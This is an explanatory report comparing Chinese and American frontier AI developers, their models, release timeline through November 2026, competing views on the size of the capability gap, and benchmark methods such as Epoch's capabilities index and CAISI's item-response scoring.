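# Chinese and US frontier AI labs compared: reasoning, multimodality and AGI research

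## The companies, the models and the vocabulary

Frontier AI models are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at a given date, and companies in the United States and China build nearly all of them. Three American developers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) have released almost every model that set a new high. A larger group of Chinese developers is behind them, by weeks according to some analysts and months according to others. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) describes the usual contrast between the two industries. American frontier companies mostly keep their models proprietary, while China is a major force in models that anyone can download, and American companies aim at artificial general intelligence, while Chinese companies care more about practical use. This contrast is rough, and both countries have exceptions.

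### The developers

OpenAI makes the GPT models and ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought large language models to the general public in late 2022. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. Anthropic offers its top model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to all users, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Google's research arm, Google DeepMind, develops the Gemini models. Google was already one of the world's largest companies when the competition between these labs began.

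xAI, Meta and Amazon rank behind these three. Elon Musk founded xAI, which makes the Grok models, while Meta and Amazon are technology giants that came to AI from other businesses. Gul names all of them as model makers but describes the frontier as a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports that a Chinese release overtook Meta's new model, Muse Wonder, and other models on one widely used index in October 2026.

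The Chinese developers have more varied origins. DeepSeek began as a side project at a quantitative hedge fund, which trades on mathematical signals. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai in Beijing in 2019 as Zhipu AI, and the company has released its GLM series of language models since March 2021. In January 2026 it listed in Hong Kong, becoming the first major Chinese AI developer to go public. This account of Z.ai comes from *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that evaluates AI models from both countries. Moonshot AI, also in Beijing, makes the Kimi models. MiniMax, which is also listed in Hong Kong, was developing a model with 2.7 trillion parameters in mid-2026, according to Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*.

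The large consumer companies also develop models. Alibaba, the e-commerce group, has the Qwen family, which includes language models and an image generator. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has the Doubao models and Seedance, which Gul ranks among the most capable video generators. Xiaomi, a maker of phones and many other devices, released its first MiMo models in 2025, and within twelve months they accounted for nearly a fifth of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which programmers reach many companies' models. Meituan, a food delivery company, trained LongCat-2.0 entirely on Chinese chips, and the model reached OpenRouter's top three by the end of June 2026. OpenRouter's figures reflect only the choices of its own customers, who consider price as well as capability.

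### How developers make a model

A large language model is a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. These strengths, called weights, make up nearly all of a model's parameters, and the number of parameters is the usual measure of its size. Software sets the weights during training by repeatedly comparing the network's output with the data, calculating the error and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce it.

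Developers begin with pre-training. They collect text, images and other data from across the internet, remove duplicates and some harmful material, and train the network on billions or trillions of examples. With text, the network learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), produced by more than 100 independent experts, reports that this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It results in a base model, which can continue a text but has not been trained to follow instructions. DeepSeek tested its base models separately in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and found that the one behind its small V4-Flash beat the one behind the older V3.2 on a wide range of tests with substantially fewer parameters, which shows that a bigger model is not always better, at least across generations.

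Post-training is all the training that follows pre-training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. When a stronger model supplies the examples, the method is called distillation. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task repeatedly, and training shifts it towards the attempts that earn reward. The reward can come from people who compare answers, or from an automatic check that a result is correct or a program runs.

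According to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, while earlier ones came largely from bigger models, more data and more computing power in pre-training. A new version number therefore need not mean a new base model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the company's most recent flagship, K3.1 Pro, as its earlier K3 with substantially more post-training, including reinforcement learning across "hundreds of downstream domains".

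Using a model after it has been trained is called inference. People usually use models through larger systems such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat window, web access and content filters. An agent is a model with tools, such as a browser or a command line, and software that lets it carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. The context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once, which is a million tokens for DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3.

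All of this consumes compute, the processing power of specialised chips and the data centres around them. Developers need compute to train models, test new methods and serve users, and a chip used for one of these jobs is not available for the others. So a claim that one company has more compute than another means little unless it specifies which use. US export controls limit the sale of advanced chips to China, which gives Chinese developers a particular reason to use compute sparingly.

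Many models reduce computation by using a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each token. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has 1 trillion parameters but activates 32 billion, according to Chen (*Chinese unicorn Moonshot launches AI model Kimi K2 in red-hot open-source market*). DeepSeek V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion and activates 49 billion, according to the programmer Simon Willison (*DeepSeek V4*, 2026). Both models therefore use about 3 per cent of their parameters for each token. The design doesn't reduce storage, so anyone running V4-Pro still has to hold all 865 gigabytes of its weights.

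### Reasoning, multimodal and open-weight models

A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until someone grinds it and stays dry until someone drowns it. A model without reasoning immediately answered "sugar cube" and then fitted an explanation to each line, including the claim that a white cube looks dark in coffee. A reasoning model listed several candidates (a pencil, coffee beans, a candle), compared them with the clues and settled on the coffee bean. The extra steps take more compute for every question, and so does the training that produces them. They help most in mathematics, code and structured science questions, where each step can be checked, but the chains can also go wrong by wandering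 or repeating themselves.

Multimodal models take in or produce more than one kind of data. A model can be strong at one of these tasks and unable to do the other. Kimi K3 accepts images as well as text, so it can read a chart or a screenshot, and Seedance produces video.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) broadly means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it more strictly, as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses human performance on "all or almost all cognitive tasks". Companies have their own definitions, so whether a forecast of AGI in a given year is plausible can depend on which definition is used.

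Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. CAISI, for example, tested GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without going through Z.ai. The developer of a closed model offers access only through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software use the model, and can keep everything else about it secret. The newsletter article *Behold Mythos!* notes that Anthropic has not disclosed the parameter count, architecture, training data or training methods of Claude Fable 5.

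Full open source requires more than open weights, including such things as the training data and code. Open weights may also come with conditions. DeepSeek released V4 under the standard MIT licence, which permits almost any use. Moonshot modified that licence for Kimi K2 to require commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name prominently, as Willison explained in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). Developers cannot recall weights after release, and users can remove safeguards from an open-weight model more easily than from a closed one.

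### Benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. The comparison fails if the questions were in a model's training data, because the score then partly measures memory. Held-out benchmarks guard against this by keeping the questions private. CAISI has one called PortBench, in which a model rewrites a command-line tool in a different programming language and evaluators run hidden tests on the result.

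Test conditions also affect scores. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics problems, the model scored 5 to 10 per cent lower without a special prompt from Z.ai. The prompt only prescribed a layout for the answer: an explanation, the exact answer and a confidence figure. Two honest evaluators can therefore publish different scores for the same model on the same questions.

### Releases from September 2024 to November 2026

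- September 2024: OpenAI released o1, which brought reasoning models to the public and a marked improvement in mathematics.
- January 2025: DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model. Its launch erased roughly $600 billion of the market value of the American chip company Nvidia, by the figure in The Next Web's *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its 'Sputnik moment'* (2026).
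- November 2025: Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model that combines long reasoning with the use of tools, as described in Neural Times' *Kimi K2 Thinking*.
- 24 April 2026: DeepSeek released a preview of V4-Pro, which Willison took to be the largest open-weight model up to then.
- 9 June 2026: Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class model for the general public, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026).
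- 16 June 2026: Z.ai released GLM-5.2, in CAISI's judgement probably the most capable open-weight model at that point.
- 16 July 2026: Moonshot launched Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters. Its early results caused alarm in Silicon Valley and Washington, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026).
- 23 October 2026: Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, called it the first model with open weights, or the promise of them, to score so highly against the frontier.
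- 9 November 2026: Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, rated much better than any earlier Anthropic model.
- 17 November 2026: OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra at exactly the price of Fable 5.2, a fifth below its own predecessor, as Willison noted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol* (2026).

GPT-6.2 Astra had a mixed reception despite good benchmark results. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*, reported that early testers of Astra and its cheaper counterpart, Sol, complained of unproductive loops and tasks that ended too soon. OpenAI replied that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements. Google also had a model near the top in October, when its Gemini 4 Argon tied with Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

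Release dates don't show exactly when a company reached a given capability. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July but didn't publish the weights until 27 July. For K3.1 Pro, it promised the weights by 4 November, twelve days after the launch. With closed models, the delay can come before any public release. Anthropic at first judged Mythos too dangerous to release, so it had a model of that class for some time before Fable 5 was available to ordinary customers.

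## Three views of who leads and why

Most analysts agree that the best American models are better than the best Chinese ones. They disagree about how large the lead is, what causes it and how much it matters. Some think the lead will last because it depends on computing power that Chinese companies cannot buy. Others think Chinese companies have nearly caught up by making better use of the chips they have. A third group thinks the two countries want different things from AI, so a single ranking is misleading. Many people hold parts of more than one view. All three groups argued over Moonshot's launch of Kimi K3 in July 2026.

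### The reaction to Kimi K3

Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July, the day before Xi Jinping opened China's annual World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. The model took first place in a ranking by Arena, a company that evaluates AI systems, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The ranking covered only front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website or app that users see. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, thought K3 might be "the single biggest release of the year", as O'Brien (2026) reported in *Chinese AI model takes US tech industry by surprise*. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* opened by declaring the "commanding lead" of the United States gone, but later noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were already building stronger systems. Moonshot's own announcement put K3's overall performance behind both Fable 5 and Sol.

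Share prices fell the next day, as investors began to doubt that American companies could stay ahead just by outspending Chinese ones on computing power. Fortune (2026) reported that TSMC, the leading chip manufacturer, fell 7 per cent and that SoftBank, which investors often treat as a stand-in for OpenAI, fell 9 per cent. Nvidia lost only 1.2 per cent. Z.ai, a Chinese rival of K3's developer, lost almost 30 per cent in Hong Kong, so K3 apparently alarmed its shareholders more than those of any American company. Chip shares had been falling before the launch, so K3's own effect is hard to isolate.

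People in Washington drew opposite conclusions from K3. David Sacks, an investor and White House technology adviser, warned that the country was in danger of losing the AI race and used the model to argue for light regulation, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Anthropic had called for tighter export controls just before the launch, arguing that Chinese rivals were closing the gap through unauthorised distillation, as Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*. By the end of July the administration was reportedly weighing a ban on Chinese models, and 25 companies, including Nvidia, OpenAI and Google, had signed an open letter against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models. Froman and McGuire (2026) mention both developments in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, an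 interview with McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations.

Other observers saw little new. The technology analyst Patrick Moorhead called the response an overreaction "shockingly similar" to the one that followed DeepSeek's release in early 2025. The fullest reply was *On Kimi K3*, by the blogger thezvi. *On Kimi K3* lists ten earlier occasions since DeepSeek R1 that had caused, or might have caused, the same alarm, and explains why it keeps coming back. A Chinese lab looks one day further behind each day it releases nothing, then seems to catch up all at once when it does release, so the gap looks smallest on launch day.

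Few people had used K3 when these verdicts came out. Moonshot's servers were so overloaded that it paused new subscriptions. The verdicts rested mainly on benchmark scores, and Moonshot had run its own tests with the model at maximum effort.

### The American lead will last

About a week before K3 appeared, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese labs were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". The line became well known because K3 seemed to refute it, as The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* recounts. But many people who study the industry still accept its reasoning.

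A lab with less compute can run fewer experiments, and it has to train smaller models and turn away users. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports in *Keeping up with the GPTs* that in one year Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai put together, and OpenAI spent even more. The cybersecurity entrepreneur Dmitri Alperovitch, quoted in AEI's *AI competition with China continues to heat up*, calls compute the "single most important input to winning". Chinese chips do not yet make up the shortfall. Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek all still rely mainly on Nvidia, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

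Some leading researchers in China are pessimistic too. At a Beijing conference in January 2026, Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put China's chance of overtaking the United States within three to five years at less than 20 per cent, according to OODA Loop's *China AI has ‘less than 20%’ chance to exceed US*.

People who expect the American lead to last accept that Chinese labs copy well, but point out that nobody can copy a model that does not yet exist. In thezvi's account, Chinese labs have chosen to be fast followers. American labs pay to find out what works, and the Chinese labs study the finished product, reproduce its techniques and train partly on its outputs. This helps them match existing models sooner but is much less useful for surpassing them, and thezvi thinks switching from following to leading would be difficult, expensive and slow. McGuire adds that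 distillation, or training on another model's outputs, gives a company only part of the training process, and that the rest takes a great deal of compute.

The American labs also have models that the public has not seen. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months before it put a model of that class on general sale. K3 came out a hundred days after the announcement, and thezvi judged it still "solidly behind" Mythos Preview, which implies a lag of three months or more. By contrast, he says DeepSeek released R1 as soon as it was usable. If other Chinese labs do the same, comparing release dates makes them look closer to the American labs than they are.

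Estimates from this side in mid-2026 were fairly consistent. thezvi put K3 at least four months behind, with a median guess of six. He also reported an estimate of about eight months from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. Greenblatt placed K3's pre-training quality about halfway between Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, then allowed for some other advantages. McGuire said six to eight months. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, said the generally accepted figure was about seven. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because these people read one another and rely on the same benchmarks.

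Reports in late November were more confident that limits on computing power and distillation would hold Chinese labs back. A US rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences when Chinese companies use large amounts of advanced American computing power in overseas data centres, and OpenAI and Anthropic had become better at blocking distillation. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter as saying that Z.ai had missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. One of them attributed the delay partly to the new safeguards and thought the chip rule could push the launch into 2027. Moonshot expected the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. The Information's *Chinese AI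 Firms Confront Dire Future* described the same two pressures, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind.

A lag of nine months is plausible. If a company releases a model every six months, its newest model is three months old on average. If the interval doubles, the average age rises to six months. The slower schedule alone would therefore increase the average lag from six months to about nine, even if each release came as close to the frontier as before. But this only holds if Moonshot loses all its overseas compute, and the reports rest on unnamed sources. Z.ai also continued to release models, including GLM-5.4 on 23 November. The company says this 750-billion-parameter model matches models three or four times as large.

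On 31 July 2026, McGuire predicted that the American lead would be larger in a year. If the lag is still six months or less in the summer of 2027, after the November rule has been in force for months, the argument from compute will have lost much of its support. It would be weakened even more if a Chinese model reached a new high before any American one on tests its developer could not have trained for. The American labs could reply that they had something better in-house, but they would soon have to release it or show results from it.

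### Chinese labs have nearly caught up

Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, published "China has caught up in frontier AI" on 18 July, two days after K3's launch. Its main claim, quoted in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026), was that the best Chinese models, conventionally thought to be six to eight months behind, had closed the gap to "something approaching a matter of weeks".

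The estimate that China was about five weeks behind is counted from public releases and assumes that K3 was nearly as good as Fable 5, which had been on general sale for 37 days. On the Artificial Analysis index, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and was behind only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap would be months if K3 was much weaker than Fable 5, or if it is counted from April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

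The American lead had also been shrinking. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reports that some experts put American technology three years or more ahead in October 2022, when the United States introduced its first controls on advanced chips. DeepSeek R1 cut that lead to months. A few commentators went further than Fedasiuk. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Moonshot is Chinese But Its AI Models Are From Another Planet* treats K3 as a possible equal of Mythos, which thezvi denies.

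The usual explanation is efficiency. Anika Somaia, who works at Google DeepMind, argued that export controls and the huge American investment in data centres both rest on the assumption that computing power determines capability. In her view, a shortage of chips forced Moonshot to invent ways to get more out of them, such as its Mooncake software. In a comment that The Decoder quotes, she wrote that a small lab "with taste" can reduce the computing power needed to build a frontier model. Moonshot, which has roughly 300 employees, says that changes to K3's architecture, data and training gave it about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of K2, a measure of how much capability a model gains from a given amount of training compute.

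The blogger ciphertalk, in *Scarcity is a systems architect*, puts the point more sharply, calling the export controls a "forced R&D subsidy" for Chinese software and arguing that American labs can be wasteful in ways that would ruin a Chinese lab. Semafor's *China demonstrates ability to overcome AI compute shortage* reports that the scarcity is easing, citing China's plentiful energy and growing chip industry.

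Those who think China has caught up also argue that its labs developed the capability themselves. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, wrote that K3's results "seem impossible to explain through distillation alone". Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, said K3 put to rest the idea that Chinese models are good only because of distillation. His comment appears in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said much the same. His view deserves some weight because it goes against the commercial interest of his employer, which has often blamed distillation for Chinese progress.

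But Ball thought the gap was longer than a few weeks. In coding work, he found K3 about level with the best public models of the first quarter of 2026, which means a lag of at least three and a half months. His assessment supports the claim that Chinese work is original but weakens the claim that it has caught up. People often conflated these two claims in July.

A more serious problem for the efficiency argument is that nobody outside Moonshot knows how scarce its chips were. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, conceded within days of his firm's "compute poor" line that a talented team and strong research had made up for much of Moonshot's disadvantage. He added that Chinese companies can easily rent chips abroad. The White House went further and said Moonshot had trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand, as McGuire reported. If that is right, K3 is partly the result of determined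 buying and is weaker evidence of what a lab can do without good chips. A 2.5-fold gain in efficiency would also leave a company with only a quarter of the effective compute of a competitor with ten times its compute, even if the competitor adopted none of its methods.

Serving the model is a further problem. Somaia concedes that a small lab may not be able to afford to serve the model it makes, and ciphertalk thinks the capacity to serve models at scale is the real American advantage. K3's servers were overloaded in its first days, which fits this view. One way around the problem is to release the weights so that other companies can run the model on their own chips.

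A few days after his report, Fedasiuk sounded less certain, telling Chow, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on." According to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *US-Chinese AI model*, he also argued that the rivalry was becoming a contest over global infrastructure, in which export controls had not stopped Chinese AI but had slowed its expansion. By October he expected China's most powerful models to stop being freely downloadable, as he argued in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* (Fedasiuk, 2026).

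The events of November test this view. If Chinese labs can replace chips with ingenuity, they should keep pace after losing some of their rented compute and their access to the outputs of American models. GLM-5.4 would be an early sign that they are keeping pace, if independent testers confirm Z.ai's claims about it. If the gap widens over the following year, the labs' efficiency in 2026 probably owed more to foreign chips and models than proponents of this view thought. A smaller but quicker test is whether K3 and its successors do as well on long, unfamiliar tasks as on public benchmarks. Ethan Mollick, who writes about the use of AI, complained in July that people had drawn conclusions from nearly saturated benchmarks without trying K3 on very hard problems.

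### The two countries want different things

Gul, writing on 28 November 2026, thinks the dispute over how many weeks or months separate the two countries distracts from a difference in how their industries are structured. He writes that a handful of US companies can build frontier-grade models, while dozens of Chinese companies produce competitive ones. The Chinese startups best known abroad are, in his view, minor players beside Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei. He asks readers to imagine Uber Eats, AT&T and Stanford all training their own models and regularly reaching the top of world rankings.

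He concludes from this that observers may be wrong to wait for one Chinese company to beat Anthropic or OpenAI on every measure. That may never happen, and different companies may instead take the lead in different fields, as ByteDance has done in video. A country with so many developers does not lose its position when one or two fail, and foreigners find it hard to guess where the next strong model will come from.

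The other half of the argument is that the two countries have different aims. In written testimony to Congress, Chan said that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI". They want a general-purpose technology that raises output in manufacturing, health care, research and government, and national programmes promote these uses. Campbell's *How China Caught Up on AI* (2026) likewise contrasts an American pursuit of breakthroughs with a Chinese bet on scale, speed and adoption. Each country can therefore be ahead at what it is trying to do. The Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI race?*, with Chan and R. David Edelman, puts the United States ahead in agents and the software around them, and China ahead in physical AI, which includes robots.

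Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the idea of a single race partly to the belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. Anyone who believes this has to care about small differences at the frontier. Without that belief, a six-month-old model running in every factory may be worth more than the world's best model running in a few offices.

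Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has developed the theory behind this last idea. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, he distinguishes a country's innovation capacity, its ability to produce advances new to the world, from its diffusion capacity, its ability to spread them through the economy. He argues that diffusion matters more with a general-purpose technology, which he defines as one that keeps improving, has uses almost everywhere, and brings its benefits only when the industries that use it also change. Electricity, for example, raised productivity after manufacturers had reorganised their factories around it. Ding's main historical case is the United States between 1870 and 1914. He attributes its rise to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts across nearly all manufacturing, and much less to dominance in the major inventions of the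 period.

Ding concluded that the importance of diffusion counts against China, although people often cite it as a reason to expect China to win. He found that China was better at producing AI advances than at using them. China ranked 83rd in the world on an index of access to and use of information technology, 67 places below the United States. Over 85 per cent of American firms used cloud computing in 2018, more than double the Chinese rate, and companies usually get AI through the cloud. China also had fewer than half as many AI practitioners as the United States. Ding added that censorship rules are poorly suited to language models, because users can ask the models about anything.

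Most of his evidence dates from 2013 to 2024, before DeepSeek R1 and before cheap open-weight models made it easier for Chinese firms to adopt AI. He also noted that the problem was not unique to China, since only 7 per cent of Americans in an April 2024 survey used ChatGPT daily. His theory may well be right even if the measurements are out of date. But a list of government programmes cannot show that China spreads AI through its economy better than the United States does. That would require current figures on adoption.

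The claim about aims also treats the Chinese state and Chinese companies as one. The Wire China's *The Moonshot Moment* (2026) describes Moonshot's staff celebrating K3 at a Beijing nightclub on 24 July, under a screen with slogans such as "K3 Scale Up!" and a cruder one about scaling K4. People who are content with a good-enough model do not behave that way. K3 was not especially cheap either, at $0.94 per task in Artificial Analysis' tests against $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol. One China analyst quoted in Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China’s burgeoning AI efforts* (2026) saw it as a risky attempt to escape the stereotype of the cheap Chinese alternative.

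This view would be hard to defend if the main Chinese developers put most of their effort into reaching the frontier first, or if American businesses were adopting AI faster and more deeply than Chinese ones. It would also fail if a lead of a few months at the frontier brought an economic or military advantage that no amount of adoption could offset, because a single ranking would then matter a great deal, whatever each government had intended.

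### The points in dispute

Six questions separate the three views, and evidence can at least narrow the disagreement on each.

- How large is the gap? Estimates for K3 ran from a few weeks to about eight months. Much of the spread comes from choices about what to compare: public or unreleased models, short coding tests or long tasks, a launch-day score or an average over the year.

- How original is the Chinese work? Gavin Leech, an AI researcher whom thezvi quotes, guessed that 15 per cent of K3's unusually large benchmark gains came from distilling Claude and 10 per cent from innovations that Western labs did not already have. He put 65 per cent down to tuning for tests and common uses, shallow generalisation and cheating. These are one man's guesses, and a reply in the same discussion objected to his treating savings on chips as separate from capability, since a lab can use the savings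 to train a larger model.

- Do the two sides have different aims? What officials want, what founders say and what companies do with their chips may all differ. The last of these is the best evidence and the hardest to get.

- Does a lead compound? If a better model speeds up the research that produces the next one, the leader pulls away. If followers get nearly the same help from slightly older models, the lag stays roughly constant. Leech doubted that Chinese labs could catch up through automated research, because it needs compute they do not have. Even a constant lag may come to matter more. thezvi thought K3 was fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models but that "the months are denser now", meaning that each one contains more progress.

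- How much compute do Chinese labs have, and how far can efficiency replace it? Rented and smuggled chips make the first part hard to answer, and the second depends on it.

- How much do Chinese labs depend on distillation? Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reported that its broadening use could undercut the chip controls, because developers can draw on the capabilities of their American rivals. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, built on domestic compute, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States, which includes distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. They want to know what would happen to the gap if American labs slowed down. A lab that depends mostly on American models would soon run out of things to copy, while one that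 depends mostly on its own work would keep going and overtake them.

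## How far behind Chinese models are, and why the measurements disagree

Since 2023, the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average, and most measurements from 2026 fall between two and eight months. One analyst's estimates for Kimi K3, based on public scores, ranged from six weeks to six months. Estimates differ because analysts average different tests and because there are several reasonable ways to convert a score gap into months.

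### Many tests on one scale

Models get nearly everything on a benchmark right within a few years, sometimes within months, and developers move on to a harder one. A model from 2023 and one from 2026 may therefore have no benchmark in common. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a statistical method for comparing such models, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses it.

Each model gets a capability C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which is always between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent, and the slope determines how fast scores rise around that point. Software adjusts all the values together to fit the observed scores as closely as possible. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared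 if other models and benchmarks link them.

Epoch AI explains that only the differences between the resulting scores are meaningful, and that a gain of 10 points should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI found that, by this measure, American companies had built every frontier model since 2023. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The data end in December 2025.

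For 2026, Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points. Chinese companies made the strongest open-weight models in the comparison, so it is nearly a comparison of China and the US. But OpenAI took eight and a half months to gain 8 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so converting points to months isn't straightforward.

Kimi K2.6 shows why the measurements disagree. Moonshot released it on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.6. It was five months behind Gemini 3 Pro, the first American model to reach that level. But K2.6 was also one of the first two Chinese models to match GPT-5, which had come out eight and a half months earlier. Both figures are correct. They differ because American scores rise in jumps, and K2.6's score fell between those of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

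The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's intervals for K2.6 (148 to 159) and GPT-5.5 (155 to 166) overlap, even though GPT-5.5 is very probably the better model.

### CAISI's method

CAISI, the US government's evaluator, uses a simpler relative of the same method. Psychologists developed item response theory to mark exams: from a table of who answered which question correctly, it estimates how able each student is and how hard each question is. CAISI treats models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

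p = σ(θ − δ).

The odds of success, p/(1 − p), are then e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their abilities. CAISI rescales ability so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success.

The same difference in ability can produce a small gap in success rates on an easy test and a large one on a hard test. In its test of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) scored GPT-5.5 at 1260 and V4 at 800. That 460-point difference means GPT-5.5 has about 14 times V4's odds of solving any task (10^(460/400) ≈ 14). If V4 solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are 14 to 1, a success rate of about 93 per cent. On an easy test where V4 solves 90 per cent of tasks, GPT-5.5 should solve about 99 per cent, a gap of 9 percentage points. On a hard test where V4 solves 10 per cent, GPT-5.5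 should solve about 61 per cent, a gap of about 51 points.

CAISI converts points to months by plotting each country's record-setting models by release date and fitting a straight line to each set. The lag is the horizontal distance between the American and Chinese lines, which was about eight months in spring 2026. A direct comparison gives the same lag, since V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was released roughly eight months earlier.

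If GPT-5 scored close to V4's 800 points, the American frontier gained about 54 points a month between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The margin of error on V4's score is 28 points, or about two weeks of progress at that rate. Sampling error therefore explains only a small part of the disagreement over V4, much less than the choice of tests does.

### Two months or eight

DeepSeek's own results put V4 level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI's results put it at eight months. CAISI had no quarrel with DeepSeek's arithmetic: it ran the public science test GPQA-Diamond itself and reproduced the company's score. The two organisations had simply chosen different tests. These are CAISI's results, as percentages of tasks solved:

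| Test | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | public | 96 | 93 | 95 | 96 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | public | 97 | 90 | 92 | 100 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | public | 96 | 92 | 94 | 99 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | public | 90 | 87 | 91 | 96 |
| FrontierScience (science) | public | 74 | 74 | 72 | 79 |
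| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | public | 74 | 73 | 79 | 81 |
| PortBench (software) | held out | 44 | 41 | 60 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | partly held out | 46 | – | 63 | 79 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | public | 32 | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| Overall ability | | 800 | 749 | 999 | 1260 |

V4 matches or nearly matches the best model on mathematics tests, but these tests no longer separate strong models. SMT 2025 has 58 problems, so the three-point gap between V4 and GPT-5.5 is fewer than two problems. OTIS-AIME has 30 problems, and the gap there is one problem. A lab that reports mostly such tests will look close to the frontier even if it is behind.

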